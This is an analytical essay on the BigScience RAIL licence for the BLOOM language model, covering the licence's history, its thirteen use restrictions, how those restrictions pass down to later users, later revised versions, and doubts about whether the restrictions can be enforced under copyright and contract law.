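# The BigScience RAIL License: open model weights with binding use restrictions

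## Where did the licence come from, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The BigScience RAIL License v1.0 is a copyright licence for an AI model. BigScience, an open research collaboration, issued it for BLOOM, a multilingual language model released in July 2022. The licence, dated 19 May 2022, lets anyone download BLOOM, alter it, host it for others and pass it on, free of charge. In exchange, users must accept a list of thirteen forbidden uses and impose the same list on everyone who gets or uses the model through them. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, a type of licence that a small group of researchers and lawyers had been promoting for several years before BigScience adopted it.

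### Weights, licences and control

A language model such as BLOOM predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. It calculates each prediction using the model weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. BLOOM has about 176 billion of them. The program that does the calculation is short by comparison and often already public. The money and effort went into producing the weights, but copying them costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further to change its behaviour, without asking its developer.

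OpenAI kept the weights of its language model GPT-3 private and offered the model only as an online service, so every request went through OpenAI's own machines. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) explain that the provider of such a service can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while a developer without that technical means "must rely on the threat of legal action".

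The licence determines what such a threat can cover. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, alter and distribute it. A licence is permission from the owner (the licensor) for someone else (the licensee) to do some or all of those things, on whatever conditions the owner attaches. Open licences are usually not negotiated; the text comes with the file, and whoever uses the file does so on those terms. If someone breaks the conditions, the licensor can sue for breach of contract or for infringement, provided the right in the weights is valid and the licensor notices the breach and is willing to go to court.

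### BigScience and BLOOM

At the start of the 2020s, few people outside large companies could study a large language model. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) give this in *BLOOM* as the reason for the BigScience project. Only rich organisations could pay for training, most of them kept their models private, and most models were trained mainly on English text. They write that, outside China, the research group EleutherAI was the only non-corporate body building such models before BigScience began.

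BigScience grew out of talks in 2021 between Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, and two French supercomputing organisations, GENCI and IDRIS. According to BigDATAwire (2022), it obtained a grant of five million processor hours on Jean Zay, a French state-funded supercomputer. In a launch statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022), BigScience valued its computing grant at about €3 million. More than 1,200 people registered as participants, and hundreds worked directly on its releases. Participants formed 30 working groups and had backgrounds ranging from machine learning to law, philosophy and anthropology. They came from 38 countries according to Le Scao and colleagues, or more than 70 according to the launch statement. BigScience was a big, loose, largely volunteer body, which matters because the licence names the licensor simply as "the participants of BigScience".

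The model learned from 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The final training run used 384 graphics processors and lasted from 11 March to 6 July 2022. The public announcement followed on 12 July, the date on GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022). The licence is older than the finished model. BigScience (2022) added the licence file to one of the smaller BLOOM models on 20 May, when the large one still had almost seven weeks of training left. The forbidden uses therefore had to be chosen from expectations of the full-sized model, which nobody could yet test in its final form.

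### The argument for restricting use by licence

The idea of a licence with behavioural-use clauses predates BigScience. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal to 2018. The RAIL Initiative, the organisation behind these licences, gives its founding year as 2019 in *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, so the proposal may have come before the organisation. The initiative's first licences covered source code and finished software, so a licence for model weights alone was new. In 2020 the initiative held a symposium on its first licences at a conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. It also began work on a technical standard with the standards body IEEE-SA.

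Contractor and colleagues explain the reasoning at length in a paper first posted in 2020 and presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2022. They first point out how general the technology has become. Much the same neural network, trained on different images, can find tumours in a mammogram, recognise faces, or tell buildings from people for an unmanned vehicle. A developer who shares such a network has little idea how others will use it.

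The existing ways to restrain users were either voluntary or slow. Companies and institutes had by then written many ethical guidelines, and the paper cites a survey of 84 of them. The guidelines agree on a good deal, but compliance is voluntary, and critics had already coined the term "ethics washing" for firms that publish principles and carry on as before. A model card, the document in which developers record what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it fails, has the same weakness. McDuff and colleagues say that such documents contain no mechanism for enforcement. Legislation is binding but slow. Contractor and colleagues give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

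The alternative was to withhold the model. In 2019 OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2, citing the risk that the full model would be used to generate deceptive and abusive text at scale. Withholding a model guards against misuse, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the model or building on it. Many developers wanted neither to withhold their models nor to release them without conditions. McDuff and colleagues add that research teams often cannot afford a custom legal agreement, so in practice they must choose between publishing without restrictions and not publishing.

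A standard licence with use restrictions was meant to solve this problem. Part of the case for it is that a model's developers know its faults better than any legislator. Contractor and colleagues show how developers could turn those faults into licence conditions more detailed than any parliament will write. One of their examples is a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States and documented as forecasting very poorly elsewhere. Its licence forbids using it for predictions outside that region. Another is an image captioner that always names something, even when the object shown never appeared in its training data, so its licence rules out use as a visual aid for blind people.

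This seems right for narrow models with documented faults. It applies less well to a general-purpose language model, because its developers cannot list in advance everything it does badly. They have to base the restrictions as much on what they object to as on what they know about the model, and they need some other authority to make the list credible. Contractor and colleagues provide for this too, by turning statements from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, into clauses against propaganda, damage to reputation and machines that pass for people.

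Contractor and colleagues expect large organisations to obey use restrictions simply to avoid the risk of being sued, since company lawyers review the licences of the software their firms use. They also give reasons for doubt. The data format JSON has long carried a licence condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil. An independent developer with little money may be unable to act against a big corporation. They concede that a licence nobody enforces could make ethics washing worse. They therefore claim only that a licence gives somebody the standing to object in court, which guidelines and model cards do not.

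### How BigScience arrived at its terms

BigScience came to the same problem through its own principles, which participants set out early on in an Ethical Charter. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, describe months of discussion across disciplines that ended in five values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The group worked by consensus, meaning it kept talking until it had dealt with all major objections. It took its method from the Confucian notion of harmony, which lets different values coexist, because it thought Western moral theories focused too much on finding a single definition of each value.

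In its charter, BigScience promised to release its language model "on an open basis, taking into account the risks". Openness and responsibility conflict once there is a model to release, and the charter leaves it to the licence and the model card to work out how to honour both. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes a charter as soft law, which needs a prescriptive document beside it before anyone can be held to it. The paper presents the licence as a direct translation of the charter, in which openness became the permission to share and modify, and responsibility became the list of forbidden uses.

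According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), BigScience participants first discussed some form of non-commercial licence. They dropped the idea because they could not pin down what counts as a commercial application, and because they found that the distinction often had little to do with the risk of harm. For example, a volunteer who floods a forum with invented news earns nothing from it, while a firm selling a translation tool may do no damage. If the concern is about particular uses, it makes more sense for the licence to name them.

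The Turing Way, an online handbook of research practice, includes a hypothetical case based on concerns that participants raised in these discussions. A doctoral researcher has built a good face-recognition model and wants other researchers to test it. She knows its limits and will describe them in a model card, which lets her warn people about misuse but not forbid it.

Writing the model card for BLOOM, which listed misuses and out-of-scope applications, helped the BigScience participants decide which uses the licence should prohibit. They also drew on scientific evidence, their own opinions, and the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, particularly its articles on banned practices and high-risk systems. Legal groundwork had begun by January 2022, when law students working with New York University spent a week on questions from the project, including which licences suit which parts of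 a machine-learning system.

BigScience based the licence on Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that permits almost any use. Contractor and colleagues had adapted their sample licence from the same text. In the preamble, BigScience (2022) explains that Apache 2.0 applied to resources used in developing the model, and that it changed the conditions for the model itself to promote responsible use as well as open access. The source code stayed under Apache 2.0, so the restrictions apply to the weights and to models derived from them. This is sensible, because the weights are the part an outsider could not easily reproduce. BigScience also says in the preamble that it does not aim to impose its values on users, which is a little hard to reconcile with thirteen binding prohibitions. Its stated purpose is the narrower one of protecting the community from inappropriate uses of its work.

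The RAIL Initiative says that it "co-developed" the licence with BigScience, in a post by Danish Contractor, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Jenny Lee and Daniel McDuff. Muñoz Ferrandis was a lawyer at Hugging Face. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative's August 2022 post about a version for models in general, lists him and Contractor as contacts and credits Lee for work on the licence. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face (posting as yjernite) described the text as the product of several conversations among many participants. Most likely, a handful of people drafted it and a much larger group debated what it should contain.

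### What other adopters wanted

BigScience's members wrote extensively about their motives, but there is less evidence about those of other developers. McDuff and colleagues held half-hour interviews with four researchers and software developers who had released projects under responsible AI licences in the previous two years. The interviewees had between 8 and 30 years of experience, and their projects included language and code models, robotics and computer vision.

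They described similar problems. One wanted to release openly but had "concerns within the community and internal values about uses of the model". Another said that existing open-source licences "didn't perfectly match our mission". A roboticist wanted terms against harming people and destroying property, which matter more when the software moves a physical machine. Several had looked through the existing licences first, and one objected that texts like Apache 2.0 were not specific to machine learning. Writing or altering a licence also seemed impractical. One said the team lacked the expertise and resources to write its own, and another had avoided altering an existing licence because outsiders would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

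Only four people were interviewed, and all had already chosen such a licence, so the interviews don't explain why other developers decided against one. The interviewers were not neutral either, since Contractor, Lee, McDuff, Muñoz Ferrandis and Jernite all co-wrote the study. Still, the developers' answers about their motives are believable, partly because they are so practical. They wanted to publish, were uneasy about some of what might follow, and needed a text that somebody else had already written.

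## What does the licence allow and forbid, and how do the bans travel?

The BigScience licence has a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and Attachment A, which lists the thirteen use restrictions. Its early paragraphs follow Apache 2.0 closely and give users very broad rights. It differs from Apache mostly in the definitions, the conditions for sharing and the use restrictions.

### The rights it grants

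In paragraph 2, every contributor to BLOOM gives the user a copyright licence to copy the model, make derivatives, distribute them and grant sublicences. This permission is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable, but "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", which include the bans. Business use is allowed unless a restriction forbids the specific application, as a BigScience member told the user Louis-P in *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model*.

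Under paragraph 3, each contributor also licenses to users any patents it owns that running BLOOM would infringe. A user loses this patent licence on the day they file a lawsuit alleging that the model or its code infringes a patent.

Both grants also cover the code and scripts for running, training and testing the model ("Complementary Material" in the licence). The use restrictions don't apply to this material. The licence doesn't cover the training data.

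### Model, derivative and distribution

The licence defines the model as the learned weights, including the copies saved during training. Derivatives include altered copies of those weights and any other model created by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text) or output in order to make the other model perform similarly. The definition names two such methods. One is distillation, in which a developer uses BLOOM's activations to train a new model to imitate it. The other is training a new model on text generated by BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues explain that the aim was to identify the expected downstream uses explicitly, including prompting, fine-tuning, distillation and use of the probabilities that BLOOM assigns to possible next words.

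The licence defines distribution just as broadly, as any sharing of the model or a derivative with a third party, including access through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). If remote access didn't count, a company could fine-tune BLOOM, keep the new model on its own servers, sell access to it and argue that it had never distributed anything.

### The pass-on duty

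Paragraph 4 lets anyone share or host BLOOM and its derivatives on four conditions. The distributor must:

- put the use restrictions, "as an enforceable provision", into any legal agreement that governs use or distribution, and notify later users that the restrictions apply;
- give each recipient a copy of the licence;
- mark any files it has changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.

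Otherwise the distributor can write its own terms, as SambaNova did in the *BLOOMChat-176B LICENSE v1.0* (2023) for a chat model derived from BLOOM.

The bans extend beyond the first recipient because the last sentence of paragraph 5 obliges the licensee to require all of its users to comply with that paragraph. Since this obligation is itself part of paragraph 5, a user who accepts the paragraph must require the same of its own users, and they of theirs.

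The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares this to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that anyone who distributes a modified program must do so under the same terms. The comparison is only partly right, because GPL-style copyleft also requires the modified source code to be available. The BigScience licence requires only that the bans be passed on, so a company can keep its version of BLOOM secret and charge what it likes for access.

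The licence is less clear about how much a distributor must do once the bans are in its contracts. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, points out that paragraph 4 creates a duty to make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from a duty to enforce them. Paragraph 4 also doesn't specify who could enforce them. Paragraph 5 doesn't make the distributor's duty clear either, since "require" could mean getting a customer's agreement, complaining about a breach or going to court. Mitchell was writing about a later version of the licence, but these two clauses are the same in both versions.

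### Output, updates and remote restriction

Under paragraph 6, the licensor claims no rights in the text a user generates, "except as set forth herein". The user is accountable for that text and its later uses, none of which may contravene the licence. So a user who generates an innocuous-looking text and later sends it to someone to harass them still breaches the licence.

Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. This right has little practical force once a model has been downloaded. BigCode, an open research project on models that write code, later adapted the licence for its own models. BigCode acknowledges in its explanation of the new version that its model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, which works only where a host can revoke a customer's access key.

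The same paragraph requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience meant this for critical failures, where an old version might cause unforeseen harm and a new one would fix it. But the wording isn't limited to such cases, and some developers feared they would have to pay for every update, even a worse one. BigCode dropped this requirement from its own licence.

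### What the text leaves out

The licence has no clause ending it when a user does something forbidden. Only a patent lawsuit ends any of its grants, and it ends only the patent licence. Because the copyright licence is "irrevocable", a licensor may struggle to withdraw it from a user who breaks the bans, but could argue that it never covered forbidden uses.

The licence names no governing law or court. A French participant in BigScience and an American user would have to work out which country's law applied before they could argue about a breach.

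The licence also does not expressly require distributors to monitor their customers or report what they find. Mitchell notes that a stronger licence could have required developers to enforce their terms and report suspected violations up the distribution chain. BigScience required neither, which makes the licence easy enough for a volunteer or a small laboratory to comply with, but a distributor who does not monitor customers may never learn of a breach.

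### The thirteen restrictions

The table groups the restrictions by subject and shows what decides whether a use breaches each one.

| Kind | Clause | Forbidden use | What decides a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (a) | Violating any applicable law or regulation | The law in force |
| Abuse | (b) | Exploiting or harming minors, or attempting to | Purpose |
| Abuse | (d) | Generating or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone | Potential for harm |
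| Abuse | (f) | Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others | The act itself |
| Abuse | (j) | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort a member's behaviour harmfully | Purpose, plus actual or likely harm |
| Deception | (c) | Generating or spreading verifiably false information to harm others | Purpose |
| Deception | (e) | Generating or spreading content without stating that a machine produced it | The act itself |
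| Deception | (g) | Impersonating others, or attempting to | The act itself |
| Decisions about people | (h) | Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights or create or change binding obligations | Effect |
| Decisions about people | (i) | Discriminating against or harming people based on social behaviour or personality | Purpose or effect |
| Decisions about people | (k) | Discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics | Purpose or effect |
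| Professional fields | (l) | Providing medical advice and interpreting medical results | The act itself |
| Professional fields | (m) | Producing information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum | Intended use, harmful or not |

The last column matters because clause (c) requires a purpose of harming others, while clause (k) can be breached without any bad intent. A student who publishes BLOOM's mistakes about Napoleon in good faith does not breach (c). But an employer who uses BLOOM to rank job applicants breaches (k) if the ranking puts women at a disadvantage, even if nobody at the company wanted or noticed that effect.

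The flat bans do the least to separate harmful uses from benign ones. Clause (l) treats a chatbot that tells a stranger to stop taking insulin the same as a tool that drafts an explanation for a doctor to correct. Clause (m) refers to a purpose, but the purpose need not be bad. Its example is predicting that someone will commit a crime, though its main wording also seems to cover a summary of country conditions that a lawyer prepares for an asylum hearing.

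These bans reflect what BigScience thought BLOOM could not do safely, whatever the user's motives. The model card, which Pistilli and colleagues reprint, warns that BLOOM produces content that "appears factual but may not be correct". It puts biomedical, legal, political and financial uses out of scope, along with scoring people for jobs, education or credit. Attachment A is narrower, with no general ban on financial or political uses, on scoring people or on sending spam, which the card lists as misuse. A bank that uses BLOOM to write market summaries and labels them as BLOOM's output goes against the card's advice but does not breach the licence.

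### A clinic at the end of the chain

Suppose a firm fine-tunes BLOOM into a general writing assistant and sells access through an API. A clinic subscribes, enters blood-test results and sends the assistant's explanations to patients.

The firm may do all of this. Its fine-tuned model is a derivative and offering it through an API counts as distribution, so the firm must pass on the restrictions even though no file leaves its servers. It must put them into its customer contract, notify the clinic that they apply and give the clinic a copy of the licence. It must also mark the files it changed, keep the existing notices and make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of BLOOM. It does not have to publish its weights or offer the service free.

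The clinic has breached clause (l) because it is using a derivative of BLOOM to interpret medical results. If the explanations reach patients without a statement that a machine wrote them, it has also breached clause (e). Having a doctor check every letter would not change the breach of (l). McDuff and colleagues compared the clauses of seven licences and summarised the medical restriction as having exceptions for professional oversight and for supervised internal research, but BigScience's own text has neither.

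Whether the firm is also in breach depends on what it did. If its contract contains the restrictions and it knows nothing of the clinic's practice, it has probably met its duties. Once it finds out, it could easily revoke the clinic's key, but the licence does not clearly require it to, which is the ambiguity Mitchell identified. If the firm left the restrictions out of its contract, it breached paragraphs 4 and 5 as soon as it sold access on those terms, even if no customer does anything forbidden. If it built and advertised the service for reading test results, the firm has itself breached (l), since paragraph 5 counts fine-tuning and running the model as use.

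If the firm left the restrictions out, the clinic's position is harder to judge. The licence defines "You" to include anyone who makes use of the model for any purpose, which on its face covers the clinic. But the clinic may never have seen the licence, and contract law determines whether the terms bind a user who hasn't.

The clinic could ask for an exception. In its post on the August 2022 version, the RAIL Initiative advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to contact the licensor, who can authorise that specific case. This is straightforward when the licensor is a company, but for BLOOM it isn't obvious who could sign for all the participants.

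### A small model trained on BLOOM's output

Suppose a developer uses BLOOM to generate 100,000 questions and answers, then trains a much smaller chat model on them. The small model contains none of BLOOM's weights, but it is still a derivative because the developer used BLOOM's output to make it perform similarly to BLOOM. The developer must attach all thirteen restrictions to it, including the medical ban, even if it gives good medical answers. Paragraph 6 doesn't remove this obligation, because its disclaimer of rights in the output is subject to the rest of the licence.

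But the purpose of the training matters. A developer who trains a detector of machine-written prose on text generated by BLOOM is not trying to make the detector perform like BLOOM, so it probably falls outside the definition. The case is harder if a stranger finds the 100,000 answers online and trains a model on them without knowing their source. The definition covers that model if the aim was to imitate the answers, but the stranger never accepted the licence.

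### The objection to the disclosure clause

A researcher posting as murawaki objected to clause (e) in the feedback thread that yjernite had opened. The researcher works on linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. A language model suits this well because it can list many natural ways to continue a sentence, and the choice among them can encode the message. Someone could then get a message past a censor by disguising it as small talk. The method works only if the censor does not suspect the text, and labelling it as machine-written would invite suspicion. The researcher described existing systems as proofs of concept with no practical utility yet, but feared that the clause would threaten the field's existence if it spread to other models.

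A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the feedback with other members. The thread records no decision after that.

The objection seems sound as a reading of the text. Clause (e) applies "in any context" and covers generating text as well as disseminating it, so even an experiment confined to the laboratory could breach it. The clause was presumably meant for bots posing as people and for undeclared machine-written articles, but it also covers a tool whose users hide the machine's role to protect themselves.

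### How later versions changed the wording

The RAIL Initiative described Open RAIL-M, the general version of August 2022, as almost the same licence, which is mostly accurate. In the RAIL Initiative's copy of the text, the ban on impersonation now applies only where the other person has not consented, with deepfakes as the example. The disclosure clause now refers to generating or disseminating content and placing it "in any context", which is hardly narrower. The medical and justice clauses did not change. According to the RAIL Initiative, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the adaptation for the image generator Stable Diffusion, omits the disclosure and impersonation clauses.

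The BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence, written for the code model StarCoder, made much larger changes. It limited the disclosure duty to content placed in a "public context", so the steganographer's laboratory work and private messages would be exempt, but a hidden message in a public post would not. Its medical clause forbids only advice or interpretation intended as a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment, so the clinic whose doctor checks every letter would have a good defence. Its justice clause covers only fully automated decision-making, so the asylum lawyer could use a summary. BigCode also added a ban on generating malware.

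These changes improve the licence because they bring the bans closer to the harms they are meant to prevent. The changes to the discrimination clauses are more doubtful. BigCode removed the words about effect, so a use breaches these clauses only if someone intends to discriminate. Discrimination by a language model is usually unintended and comes from its training data. The employer whose ranking disadvantages women would breach BLOOM's clause (k) but not BigCode's equivalent, though the employer might still break a national law and so breach clause (a).

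BigCode narrowed the bans but applied them to more models. Its definition of a modified model omits the requirement that the new model be meant to perform similarly to the original, so the detector trained on machine-written prose would probably count as one. BigCode also made compliance with the restrictions an express condition of the copyright and patent grants, and it removed the word "irrevocable".

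The duty to pass on the restrictions became more flexible. A distributor can use BigCode's restrictions or a similar set that serves the same purpose. BigCode gives the example of a company that already has comparable terms in its standard contracts and would rather not attach a second list. This makes compliance easier, but the wording can now change slightly each time the model is passed on.

Such variation is already common among responsible AI licences. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found that licence writers had added, removed and rewritten clauses. Their tool for generating licences starts from ten mandatory restrictions and offers fifteen optional ones. McDuff and colleagues noted in an earlier study that a developer who combines components under different licences of this kind will most likely have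 to follow the stricter set of restrictions. A product that includes both BLOOM and StarCoder would therefore be subject to both BLOOM's flat medical ban and BigCode's malware ban.

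## Can the restrictions be enforced?

By 2025, five years after the first academic argument for such licences, their use restrictions had not been tested in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, wrote that they knew of no model creator that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was plain. They doubt that such a case would go well, because claims for infringement and for breach of contract both face difficulties, mostly due to the nature of model weights.

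### Is there copyright in weights?

Under US law, a copyrighted work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated material requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley extend this reasoning to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automatic process sets the weights. BigScience did not individually choose the values of BLOOM's 176 billion weights.

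Their other argument is that weights may be too functional for copyright. The US Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from protection, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. Weights are a strong candidate for this exclusion because they are in effect the procedure that turns a model's input into its output.

The best counterargument is that people can't easily read object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, either, yet copying it wholesale is infringement, as a US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). Someone who downloads BLOOM also copies the whole file, whereas the defendants in the cases on function had mostly copied some element of a program, such as its interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a programmer's source code into object code, so the object code still contains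 human expression, while weights have no human-written original.

That reply seems right, though it is a prediction about what courts will do. BigScience could try to answer it in two ways. First, it might have a copyright in its selection of training text, because it chose and documented text in 46 languages rather than scraping whatever was online. But the weights would be a derivative work of the corpus only if they were substantially similar to it, and Henderson and Lemley think that will rarely be true of a model. Second, BigScience could rely on its copyright in the code that runs the model, which it probably does have. But the use restrictions don't cover the code, and other software can run the weights.

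EU law looks similar. Copyright there protects an author's own intellectual creation, which also requires creative choices by a person, and Henderson and Lemley cite a 2021 article by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that raises much the same doubts about models under EU law. The EU also has a database right, which the United States lacks. It protects investment in gathering existing material into a collection of independent, individually accessible items. BLOOM's training corpus fits that description much better than its weights, which have no meaning individually.

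### If there is copyright, does a forbidden use infringe it?

Even if a court found copyright in the weights, BigScience would still have to show that violating a use restriction is infringement. In US courts, it can be if the restriction is a condition, which limits the copyright permission itself. If the restriction is a covenant, a promise that comes with the permission, violating it is only a breach of contract.

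In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the terms of an open-source licence as enforceable copyright conditions. Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach is linked to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. That case concerned a bot that played World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's terms forbade such bots, but the court treated the ban as a covenant rather than a condition, because cheating at a game does not in itself infringe copyright.

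The pass-on duty fares well under this test because paragraph 4 permits distribution "provided that" the distributor meets its conditions, and distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights. The thirteen bans are more like Blizzard's rule about bots. Harassing someone with text from BLOOM misuses the model, but the harassment doesn't itself copy the weights. BigScience could answer that running the model loads a copy into memory, and that its permission to copy is "subject to" the whole licence. BigCode's later licence would strengthen that argument because it makes compliance with the bans an express condition, but calling the bans conditions may not satisfy a court that looks for a link to copying.

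A defendant could also plead copyright misuse, a doctrine that stops owners from using copyright to gain control it was not meant to give them. In the founding case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. The BigScience licence, by contrast, lets anyone build and sell a rival to BLOOM. The licence's weakest point is its definition of a derivative, which includes models trained on BLOOM's output even though they contain none of its weights. But BigScience gains no commercial advantage from those models, so a misuse defence would probably fail.

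### Can contract law fill the gap?

A licensor can form a contract without owning a copyright, but only if the user agrees to the terms. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit enforces terms that a user must click to accept and refuses to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Notices beside a sign-in button fall in between. A licence file next to a set of downloadable weights looks closest to the unenforceable kind, unless the host makes users click to accept it. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so a later user may have seen no terms.

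Even a valid contract may give way to federal law. The Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and this can apply to material that copyright does not protect. US courts disagree about how far it affects contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence on a database because an agreement binds only those who make it, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow this approach.
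- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out a contract claim by a lyrics website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions. The site didn't own the lyrics, and its terms tried to control copying all the same.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California district judge, William Alsup, rejected claims against a company that collected and sold public posts. In his view X was using its terms to build "its own private copyright system".

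Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms have better prospects here than bans on competition. A ban on impersonation protects privacy and reputation, and a ban on unauthorised professional advice protects public safety, so neither is really about copying. Judge Alsup accepted that privacy laws fall outside his reasoning. Henderson and Lemley still warn that if other courts adopt his approach, even responsible-use terms could face strong challenges.

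The BigScience licence's medical ban has little to do with copying, which makes it stronger as a contract term but weaker as a copyright condition. The duty to pass the restrictions on regulates distribution, so it makes a good copyright condition, but without copyright in the weights it starts to look like the private system that Judge Alsup rejected. Henderson and Lemley argue that open-source terms work because the owner can withdraw permission to copy, which the licensor of an open-weight model cannot do without copyright.

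BigScience would also struggle to prove a financial loss, because it charges nothing for BLOOM and claims almost no rights in its output. A court might order the user to stop, but Mitchell observes that such an order may be all a licensor can win. He adds that the order would have no "cash value", while the lawyers would still expect to be paid.

### Who could sue the clinic?

The clinic that feeds blood tests to a BLOOM-based assistant has a contract with the firm that sells it access. If that contract contains the use restrictions, the firm can sue the clinic or, more likely, revoke its key. But the firm may not want to act against a paying customer. If the firm left the restrictions out of the contract, BigScience could sue the firm. This would be BigScience's best case, because the defendant would be known, took the model under the licence, and broke a duty tied to distribution.

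A direct claim by BigScience against the clinic is much harder. Even if copyright covers the model, it is little help because the clinic only sends requests to a copy on the firm's servers. The lawyer Kate Downing argued in 2023 that BigScience has no contract with later recipients.

BigScience could reply that every copy of the licence is a new offer from BigScience, which the recipient accepts by using the model. Paragraph 4 requires the firm to give recipients a copy of the licence, which is worded as an agreement between "You" and the participants of BigScience. "You" includes anyone who uses the model, and each contributor grants copyright permissions directly to "You".

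But the clinic does not agree to a document just by receiving it. The clinic has already agreed to the firm's terms and needs no copyright permission from BigScience to send a request. BigScience also defined "Licensor" to include people who distribute the model, so the firm may be the clinic's only licensor. Downing's argument therefore seems right for customers of a hosted service, but it is weaker for someone who downloads a modified BLOOM with the original licence attached, since that person copies the weights and receives the terms with them.

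A patient harmed by a wrong explanation might want to sue under the licence too. Mitchell describes a similar case in which a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He could not tell from the text whether he, BigScience or the company would have the right to sue. He compares it with a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that bought Vizio televisions and claimed the right, as a purchaser, to enforce the open-source licence on their software. The legal issue there is whether a contract was meant to benefit an outsider enough for that outsider to enforce it. The BigScience licence has no clause giving outsiders this right, so a patient would have to persuade a court that the bans imply it.

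BigScience would have trouble bringing a claim, since the licensor is identified only as its "participants". A court would want to know which of the more than 1,200 people who registered own rights in the weights, whether their employers own those rights instead, and who may act for the rest. The licence defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, which identifies no one if nobody owns a copyright. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate to enforce the licence because it hosts the model and has lawyers, but the licence does not appoint it to do so.

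Downing and Mitchell both object to vague wording as well. Mitchell would have preferred distributors to require that users "agree to" comply, because lawyers recognise "agree" as contract language. Some of the bans are also vague, and reasonable people will disagree about when a harsh restaurant review "disparages" the owner. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be harder on vague restraints and think highly specific ones have the best chance of being enforced. By that standard, the flat medical ban, though crude, is one of the easier ones to enforce, because BigScience would only have to show that the clinic used the model to interpret results. Under BigCode's fairer version, a licensor would also have to prove that the clinic meant the output to replace professional advice.

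### Detecting misuse

Nobody can enforce the restrictions until someone notices a breach. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence to these licences were "severely lacking". Open-source projects find violations through automatic code scans, manual review and public reports. A scan can show that a product contains a restricted model, but it is much less likely to show what customers do with the product. Reading the output may not help either, since a clinic's letters, for example, would look the same whichever model generated them.

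Researchers are working on two partial remedies. A fingerprint is a hidden behaviour that lets a developer recognise its own model inside someone else's product, and a watermark is a statistical pattern in the output that marks it as coming from a particular model. Either might help prove that a text came from BLOOM, but could not show that the text was medical advice to a patient or that the sender meant to harass someone. McDuff and colleagues concede that little infrastructure exists for identifying violations, even when a model and its output can be traced. They suggest better channels for public complaints, and expect some developers may instead try to disable a model's abilities in sensitive areas before releasing it.

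A company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a user without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer whose chatbot imitated Dean Phillips, then a US presidential candidate. The license reserves BigScience's right to restrict use remotely, but that right doesn't enable BigScience to disable downloaded copies.

A licensor can also ask a website to remove a copy. Meta tried this in March 2023, when it sent takedown requests about unofficial copies of its Llama model under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on removing infringing material from the internet. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Meta objected to the copying itself, but BigScience allows copying, so it could object only to copies whose distributors had broken the licence. It would also still have to claim copyright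 in the weights. Removing a copy from a website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### Do the terms even reach later users?

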